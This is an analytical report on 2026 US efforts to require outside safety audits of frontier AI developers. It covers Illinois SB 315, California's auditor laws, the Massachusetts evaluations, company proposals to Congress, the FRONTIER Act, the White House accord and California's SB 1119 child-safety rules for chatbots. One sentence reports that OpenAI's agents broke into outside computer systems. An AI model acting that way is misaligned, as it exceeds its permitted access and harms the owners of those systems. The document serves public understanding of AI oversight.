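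The first time a company skips the audit or breaks its own framework, it risks a fine of as much as $1 million. The maximum rises to $3 million if it does so again. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs about $1 million or more, so the first fine might be less than the cost of the audit. Bad publicity and the higher fines for repeat violations would have to provide most of the deterrent.

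### Why the audits start in 2028

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). That gives companies almost 18 months from the governor's signature to prepare. The California committee that added an audit requirement to SB 53 in 2025 had proposed giving them more than four years.

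The act gives no reason for the date. The NYU Stern Center argues that it gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and expects the law to encourage more firms to enter the market. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, said an audit industry was already developing and included large international accounting firms. Akerman is less sure there will be enough auditors by 2028.

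Illinois set no conditions for the start of its audit requirement. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although none yet exist specifically for frontier AI safety. The act doesn't exempt a developer that can't find a competent auditor, whereas the EU code of practice excuses a company whose search for an evaluator fails. However, the act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the public may not see any results until well after January 2028.

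Opponents can also use the 18 months to challenge the law. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect, after companies had lobbied against it for years and xAI had filed a lawsuit that the federal government joined. Akerman thinks the Illinois law is less vulnerable. It covers a narrower set of risks, has the governor's strong support, and passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

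Illinois legislators also prepared for a federal law. A developer can meet its Illinois duties by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if those rules require audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's. Voluntary federal testing of the kind OpenAI proposed in 2025 would not qualify. Congress could still override the Illinois law entirely.

### Support and opposition in Illinois

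OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a baseline for every leading developer. OpenAI had earlier supported a rival Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability. SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue, so OpenAI could support it without accepting more liability to them.

The audit was a bigger change for OpenAI. Calvin told Politico that he would have expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws, without audits. He was pleasantly surprised, and thought OpenAI might have deliberately changed its approach after its earlier lobbying failed.

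The trade associations opposed the bill, largely because they thought it came too early. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said Illinois had not yet set the standards or found the qualified evaluators needed for the audits. It wanted the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote, and its chief executive called the plan "all liability and no standards". NetChoice, another trade group, also opposed the bill.

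Politico reports that super PACs (political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Google and Meta, both CCIA members, spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. Another super PAC network, partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent well over $1 million against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor when he ran for Congress.

The market for audits is immature, as the associations said, but SB 315 creates only about a dozen procedural audits a year. TechNet's complaint about subjectivity is stronger. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, though the company can make the wording more precise.

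### Checking companies against their own promises

Critics object that this kind of audit lets companies choose the standards they are audited against. The NYU Stern Center, which supports the law, gives the example of a developer that says it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could not find a breach of that statement, because the company would comply with it whether or not it consulted anyone.

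The penalties could make this problem worse. A company that promises three weeks of outside testing and stops after two has broken its framework and can be fined, while one that promises only "suitable" testing runs less risk, even if it does less. The audit requirement that California legislators removed from SB 53 would have made auditors report any part of a company's protocol that was too unclear to check. Illinois does not explicitly require its auditors to do this.

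The NYU Stern Center replies that a modest audit is feasible while experts still disagree about how to measure safety. It wants Illinois to publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and other states to set minimum standards for the frameworks. Akerman argues that the Illinois law should be helped in a First Amendment challenge because it doesn't tell companies what their models may say and requires mostly factual disclosures. A law that judged the models directly might be harder to defend.

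Making companies keep promises that were previously voluntary also has some value. The ten compulsory subjects stop a developer from leaving out an awkward one, such as the risks of its internal models, although the developer can still write something weak under each heading. Massachusetts legislators tried to fix this by requiring an outside judgement of the risks themselves.

### California's rules for auditors

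California first tried to increase the supply of auditors. By 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom had approved two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to MLex (2026). Neither bill requires developers to be audited.

California's SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems. A state agency will bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for these organizations. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity. It also bans unregistered auditors from offering or carrying out AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills. Under both laws, developers can choose whether to use an auditor.

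These rules could also help with the Illinois audits. Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but leaves the developer to find one. A developer could look for candidates on California's register and use the working groups' standards to help compare them. The ban on unregistered auditors is meant to improve the supply of auditors, but it could temporarily reduce that supply if registration is slow.

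OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI endorsed them along with two others, including SB 1119 on children's use of chatbots. OpenAI wrote that it had not previously supported some of the four but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. It would still prefer the federal government to require technical assessments, because federal law could set uniform rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

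BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was acting while national and international standards were still developing. It wanted the state to build on that work instead of creating a separate system. The concern is reasonable if California's standards conflict with others. But the opponents of SB 315 had complained that states were requiring audits before creating the standards and finding the auditors. California was working on both before requiring any audits. The shortage of auditors will last longer if states have to wait for others to finish the standards before they can begin organising auditors.

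Virginia is moving more slowly. Its legislature has told a state commission to study how to license independent AI auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December 2026).

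### Outside evaluation every four months in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal is part of a $575 million economic development bill, which the state Senate passed just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). An amendment to the bill, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly audit in almost the same words as the Illinois law, and would add two duties that the Illinois law lacks.

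A large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would describe how the developer's models could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards the developer uses and how much risk remains, with enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion. An independent evaluator would assess the same risks at least every 120 days. The evaluator would examine whether the models can automate AI research, check the reasoning in the developer's latest report and state any disagreement with it.

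| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow the law and its own framework? | How serious are the risks, and is the company's assessment of them sound? |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Access | All material reasonably necessary | The same, with access to the most capable models and answers to relevant questions |
| Who publishes the report | The company | The evaluator, with a link from the company |
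| Start date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Still under negotiation |

Suppose a company rates the risk of its model helping with a biological weapon as low because the model refuses dangerous requests. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the company ran the refusal tests it had promised. A Massachusetts evaluator could also try to get around the refusals and publish a different conclusion about the risk. The state could not use that conclusion to stop the company's work, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

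Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also supported it. The bill's supporters have a good argument for frequent checks, because a developer may release several models between yearly audits.

OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarises a report by The Information. Google's opposition is consistent with its 2026 proposal to delay substantive audits until standards exist. OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August asking them to follow Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

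OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators feared, and that inconsistent state laws would cause confusion.

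The claim about confusion is weak for the audit, because the two states' requirements are so similar that one audit might satisfy both. The evaluations would be extra work, but they don't conflict with the Illinois law. OpenAI's warning about delays needs more evidence, since the amendment doesn't make a company wait for an evaluator's report before releasing a model. Evaluations could still take up the time of staff who would otherwise be preparing a release.

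Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for companies of this size. Three evaluations a year would cost between $900,000 and $1.8 million if each cost as much as the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend less than 0.4% of it on these evaluations.

The supply of evaluators is a bigger problem. If Massachusetts covered the same dozen developers as Illinois, they would need at least 36 evaluations a year as well as 12 audits. The amendment requires the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and support new organisations entering the field. But this plan is due up to a year after the act takes effect, while the evaluations are due to begin on 1 January 2027. The first evaluators might start work before the state has decided who is qualified. Legislators could fix this by requiring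 one evaluation per developer each year at first, and more once the plan is in place.

The bill had not passed by early December. The House version, approved by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, contains no rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. The session ends on 5 January, and unfinished bills will not carry over, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House's chief negotiator has warned that legislators may not finish all 12 bills in negotiation, though his Senate counterpart is optimistic. If legislators agree in the last days of the session, the start date they wrote in July will have passed, and companies will have no time to prepare unless the final text changes that date.

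### One baseline or rising duties

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". Lehane told Politico that he wanted the big states to "come together and mirror each other", creating a national standard without waiting for Congress. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July, lists the elements that states should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned that going beyond these would lead to "policy creep", and wanted federal experts with access to classified systems to handle highly technical reviews.

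That last argument has some merit, because testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require secret information that a private evaluator in Boston could not obtain. It is less convincing for cyberattacks or loss of control, which outside evaluators already study.

Lehane said his plan follows the technology industry's data privacy campaign, in which lobbyists persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws. Congress never passed a national privacy law, and privacy advocates widely saw the state laws as too favourable to the industry. A shared baseline can therefore last for years at whatever level the first few states choose. That would suit a company that wants predictable rules, but would benefit the public only if the baseline was strict enough.

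Anthropic wants successive states to add stronger duties. Fernandez wrote that the Massachusetts bill "raises the bar on AI safety". Terms.Law (2026) describes the approach as a ratchet, in which Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and then progressively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Because developers sell the same models across the country, the strictest state could in practice set the standard for every state. But companies would have to keep adjusting to new requirements, and a badly designed duty in one state could affect users everywhere.

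Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the Massachusetts duties, which might require less new work from it than from its competitors because it already publishes risk reports and has let METR review one of them. The duties may still be wise, and legislators can examine Anthropic's reports and the METR review as a working example.

The two companies' positions moved closer in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI's Lehane now urged states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", and said that harmonising their laws did not mean freezing them. He supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill but did not mention its evaluations every four months. Both companies were also asking Congress for national requirements. One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override new state duties on frontier AI audits.

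## Federal audit proposals of 2026 and the companies' rival timetables

While states were passing audit laws, AI companies were telling Congress what a federal law should contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published plans in June 2026, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a rival view in August. A year earlier, most of these companies had asked the White House for voluntary testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now accepted that outsiders should check their safety work, but disagreed about which check should come first and whether anyone could stop a release because of it.

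### Which check comes first

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes the earliest date. A developer would have to start using at least one independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would examine the developer's models and safeguards and assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

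The developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator would publish a review of it. The review would cover whether the reasoning was sound, whether the developer had redacted too much, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. This is close to a substantive audit, except that the evaluator would give an opinion instead of measuring the developer against a fixed standard.

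Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would certify once a year that they had followed their own safety frameworks, and could be fined for material misrepresentation. Anthropic does not ask for an outside procedural audit.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes starting with the procedural audit. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with safety requirements and their own frameworks, much as Illinois will require. CAISI would later evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI-certified organisations would also carry out periodic technical assessments, whose first priorities would include progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development. OpenAI sets no date for either the evaluations or the assessments. Accepting a mandatory evaluation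 was still a considerable change for the company, which in 2025 had wanted federal testing to stay "purely voluntary".

Google also puts procedural audits first, and wants established audit firms to carry them out every year. It asks for three protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. A company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report. The final report would go in confidence to the industry-funded regulator Google proposes, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), whereas Illinois will make companies publish a redacted copy.

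The first of these protections could badly weaken the audit. A procedural audit is meant to check whether staff did what the documents describe, and an auditor who sees only a fixed set of documents can't easily do that. Google has a better case for confidentiality, because a report on unfixed security weaknesses would help attackers. But the report can redact those weaknesses without hiding the other findings from customers and the public.

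*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026), a comparison of five developers by Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, notes that Meta's main policy statement does not mention outside audits. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg proposes that developers share intermediate versions of a model with the government during training, and commit engineers and other resources to securing critical infrastructure. Officials could then examine new models earlier than they could in a test just before release. They would still need to test the finished product, since a partly trained model may lack both the abilities and the safeguards of the public version.

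Microsoft's position is harder to date. Pielemeier and colleagues take it from a 2023 blueprint in which a new regulator would license powerful models before deployment, and license the data centres that train them. Outside testing would be part of obtaining a licence rather than a separate yearly audit. Microsoft favoured voluntary frameworks in its 2025 submission to the White House, so the blueprint may not describe what the company would support now.

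### Who could stop a release

Anthropic wants governments to have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It calls the design debatable and offers a range of options. A government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The company has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
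- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To limit the agency's power, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would make the choice of evaluator very important, because the agency could do little about a danger that both the company and the evaluator had missed. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

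Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response to them. OpenAI also wants the law to set a deadline for each evaluation, after which the developer could release the model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished.

If the deadline is 30 days and CAISI needs 45, the company could release its model on day 31 with no findings to disclose. Congress could therefore make the disclosure duty meaningless by underfunding CAISI. Without a deadline, though, a slow agency could block a release, a power Congress never meant to give it. Legislators could keep the deadline but require the company to announce that the evaluation was incomplete, and let CAISI finish it after the release.

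Under Google's plan, a company would attest to the FARO before releasing a materially new model that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as certification rather than a discretionary government power to block releases.

Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review period before release. He prefers working closely with the government to "a rigid process and review timeline", according to TechCentral.ie. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models advance rapidly.

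A month's delay could matter if the American lead is only a few weeks, but Zuckerberg's warning applies only to checks that must finish before a release. A yearly audit doesn't delay any release, and an evaluation that runs alongside the company's own final tests may add little time. His warning is therefore a reason to keep pre-release reviews short, but not much of a reason to oppose audits. Meta also has a commercial interest in the question, because flexible rules for open models would give it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, as TechCentral.ie points out.

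In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's June paper. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training as well as risky releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that outside evaluators could examine it first. Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait as an experiment.

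| Company | First outside check | Government power to stop a release | Who sees the findings | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluator's opinion on the risks | Yes, with several possible designs | The public, from the evaluator | Override only if federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals |
| OpenAI | Yearly compliance audit | No | The public, from the developer, for CAISI's evaluations | Override frontier safety laws once a full federal framework exists |
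| Google | Yearly procedural audit | No discretionary power | The FARO, in confidence | Federal government should lead on national security |
| Meta | None; government sees models during training | No | The government | None reported |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combines a yearly procedural audit, a substantive audit and an emergency power to stop a model. The bill's text, dated 22 July 2026, divides developers into three tiers.

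| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
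| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill's revenue threshold for a large developer is much lower than Illinois's $500 million in a single year. The bill would therefore cover a company that spends heavily on training before it has many customers.

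The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could become a weakness. Anthropic, which sets its own threshold at 10²⁵ operations, expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If it does, Congress would have to amend the act to cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year, starting within one year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework. The rules on independence, access and publication closely follow the Illinois law, but the penalties are heavier. Each day of a violation would count separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a company 30 days late in hiring an auditor could owe $30 million, compared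 with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The one-year deadline applies to publishing the framework and hiring the auditor, not to finishing the audit. A company could do both on the same day, which would leave the auditor with little past conduct to compare with the framework. This matters less for developers that already publish a framework under California law.

A very large developer would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only the company's own staff use. It would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the company would have 14 days to explain its plan, and the verifier would have another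 seven to give an opinion on it.

This second duty would begin one year after the department first licensed a verifier with the capacity to take on the work. The department would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence and no final date by which the duty must begin.

**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully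 could go to prison for up to ten years.

In return, companies would be assured that no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could challenge a final order in court, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

States could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. They could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

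The emergency power and the limit on state laws would both apply from enactment, because the bill sets no later start date for either. The bill also does not define "new". If the word covers only duties created after the federal act, the California and Illinois laws would survive. If it covers every state duty on these subjects, California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks, while companies would have a year before the federal version applied.

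OpenAI supported part of the bill in September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the requirement for independent audits at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI had already recommended yearly federal audits in June, so the new step was backing them in a particular bill. The bill's emergency orders go beyond OpenAI's June plan, in which CAISI could not block a release.

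A few days earlier, Lehane had written that Congress should act before it adjourns and that the greater risk was now "waiting too long". In mid-September, CBS News described the bill as bipartisan and still before lawmakers. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement, which President Trump signed on 29 September with senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt robust internal controls and work with an independent external auditor who would assess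 whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no law enforces it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. But the accord itself suggests that turning the steps into legislation may make sense over time.

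By signing, Meta agreed to hire an outside auditor. Zuckerberg's August paper had proposed government access to models but no outside auditor. Microsoft and Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, did not sign.

The September accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, after meeting a White House task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

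| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

None of these deadlines is for finishing an audit or publishing its results. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract with an auditor who reports in 2028, or only to the board.

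Companies have often argued that audits should wait for standards, yet these six agreed to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. This order is sensible because an auditor can point out that a proposed control is too vague to check while the company can still rewrite it. Legislators could do the same by requiring companies to appoint auditors first and complete the audits later.

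### If a law passed on 1 January 2027

The table shows when each plan would require a developer to bring in an outside party, assuming Congress enacted the plan on 1 January 2027 and the developer was already large enough for every duty in it to apply.

| Plan | Duty | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (no law needed) | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Engage an independent evaluator | 1 July 2027 |
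| FRONTIER Act | Hire a compliance auditor | 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Retain a licensed verifier | One year after the first suitable licence |
| OpenAI | Hire a compliance auditor | No date given; the end of 2027 if the yearly duty began at once |
| OpenAI | Have CAISI evaluate a model before release | Once CAISI has enough capacity |
| Google | Undergo a procedural audit | No date given |
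| Google | Undergo a substantive audit | After the FARO has adopted standards |
| Meta | None | None |

By July 2027, Anthropic's plan would have an outside evaluator starting to assess how dangerous the models are. The FRONTIER Act would bring in its first outside auditor six months later, in January 2028, and that auditor would only check whether the company had kept to its framework.

The deadline for very large developers to retain a verifier would depend on when the department licensed a suitable one. The licensing rules would be due on 30 June 2027. If the department licensed a verifier that day, developers would have until 30 June 2028 to retain one, and the first report would follow by about the end of that year. Nothing in the bill prevents the department from taking two more years to find an applicant it trusts, which would move the deadline to 30 June 2030.

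Companies that become large developers later would have less time to hire an auditor. A company that first qualified as a large developer on 1 December 2027 would have until 29 February 2028, because the 90-day deadline would then be later than the one-year deadline.

In this example, the federal deadline for hiring an auditor falls on the day the Illinois audits begin, so a federal law that overrode the Illinois audit would cause almost no delay. If Congress instead enacted the law on 1 July 2027, the federal deadline would be 1 July 2028, six months after the Illinois date.

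### Do the methods and auditors exist?

Critics can object that these plans rely on methods and auditors that are not yet available. The companies partly concede this. Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Google would postpone substantive audits until there are benchmarks and standards, and OpenAI would postpone mandatory government testing until CAISI has grown.

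The objection is weak against procedural audits, which don't require agreement on how to measure a model's danger. The December pledge will also test the supply of auditors. If all six companies hire a competent auditor by the end of the month, it will be hard to oppose a 2028 deadline by citing a shortage. If some of them fail despite a serious search, legislators will have better evidence of a shortage than the trade associations gave them in Illinois.

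Anthropic's evaluators would have a harder task, but they would give opinions rather than certificates. An evaluator could usefully conclude that a company had too little evidence to call its risk low, even if nobody could measure the true risk. METR has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Brundage and colleagues thought moderately deep audits could be ready by mid-2026 with investment. Six months therefore looks feasible for a few developers, although the first reviews would probably vary in quality.

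Evaluators' mistakes would matter more if an agency could block a model because of their findings. A wrong finding could then keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through. Anthropic suggests that legislators could start with lighter enforcement and strengthen it as evaluators improve.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face the greatest difficulty. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, so two competent verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

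Under the licensing test, the department would have to find every part of a verifier's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached the acceptable level. Officials might be so cautious that they license nobody for years, or they might accept weak methods under pressure to get the system started. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had passed later failed the test. Specialist groups might hesitate to apply on those terms, even though the bill would protect them from most lawsuits.

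Legislators could keep the verifiers but give them a narrower task at first, such as checking whether a company's tests could detect the dangers named in its framework. The bill already requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many licensed verifiers exist and how much work they can take on. Congress could use the first report to set a final deadline for the full assessment.

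OpenAI's condition also needs a measure of when CAISI has enough capacity. OpenAI notes in its June paper that developers already work with CAISI on evaluations before release, so CAISI has some of the necessary capacity now. But OpenAI does not propose how many staff or evaluations would be enough. Without a number, companies and officials could disagree for years about whether the duty had begun.

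The emergency power shows that a law need not always wait for mature methods. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods for judging an imminent risk, the department must apply them before issuing a final order, but it can issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. The bill allows a rough judgement in an emergency because waiting for a better one could defeat the purpose. The order expires, which limits the damage from a wrong decision.

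### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Some supporters of strict rules share the concern. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

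Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, makes the most detailed case. In the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them and set the pace of development, which he calls a cartel. His main example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing how others could qualify. These firms collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Gomez writes that there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

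Gomez also cites a 1985 European exemption from competition law for car manufacturers, who had argued that they should control who could sell and repair modern cars because the cars were complex and safety-critical. He sees the same reasoning in the largest AI companies' requests to be allowed to coordinate on safety.

The thresholds exclude small competitors, so there is little support for the claim that audits would shut them out. A company that barely counted as large under the FRONTIER Act would have spent about $333 million a year on AI development. An audit costing $1 million, roughly Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately deep one, would add 0.3% to that.

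The rating-agency comparison is more useful. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the error Gomez describes in the 1975 decision, since the department would have to publish its licensing rules and the Government Accountability Office would look for barriers to new verifiers. But each developer would still choose its own verifier, and the bill does not prohibit the developer from paying it directly. A verifier that wanted to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's suggestions to pool funding and assign verifiers randomly would address that problem better.

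Gomez's concern about who writes the rules applies most clearly to Google's plan. Companies would fund the FARO and have representatives on its board, and the audit reports would be confidential. Google answers that private regulators in other industries, such as the body that oversees the auditors of public companies, work under government supervision and can have their rules vetoed by the government. It also argues that an industry-funded body could pay enough to attract experts. Those are real advantages, but the plan could have them without industry seats on the board or confidential reports.

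Anthropic may also be influencing legislation in ways that suit it. The Massachusetts Senate's July amendment shares several features with the plan Anthropic published the month before, including risk reports every six months and evaluators who must state where they disagree with the company. The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic drafted any of the amendment, and senators may have chosen these features on their merits. Still, these duties might require less change from Anthropic than from its competitors.

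The critics have their own interests. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, and the White House, which Sacks advises, has preferred to let companies police themselves. Lehane responds to the accusation by saying that frontier laboratories already set most of their own safety rules, and that public standards and independent checks would replace those rules.

This reply has some force, because companies can dominate a system that has no regulator. Under the White House accord, the six signatories write their own internal standards and hire their own auditors, and no law allows anyone to reject either. Legislators can also adopt a duty that a company proposes without granting the protections it wants. For example, they could adopt Google's proposal for yearly audits but require the reports to be public, or adopt Anthropic's proposal for evaluators but have an agency assign them.

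## Child-safety rules for chatbots

California has also written rules for chatbots that children use. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which will require outside audits from 2029. A year earlier, legislators had removed an audit requirement from a milder bill, SB 243, after industry objected. OpenAI supported SB 1119 but had lobbied against another child-safety bill in 2025.

### What SB 1119 requires

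The law covers companion chatbots, which respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Some companies sell them as friends or romantic partners. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify too, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. Customer-service bots, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices are exempt.

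From 2027, another California law will let parents enter a child's age when they set up the child's phone, and the phone will send each app the user's age bracket without identifying the child. If the user is a child, the chatbot company must apply its protections for children. A company that doesn't want to check ages can apply them to everyone instead.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a teenager can by default chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day. The company must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though it may provide memory to 16- and 17-year-olds if it adds safeguards. Only a parent can change these settings.

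The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual material, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

The company needs a protocol for self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service. If it finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis helpline. Notifying a parent becomes mandatory only once the company knows that the conversations have led to serious self-harm or death, and only if notification is practicable. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the requirement more broadly, reporting that companies will have to alert parents.

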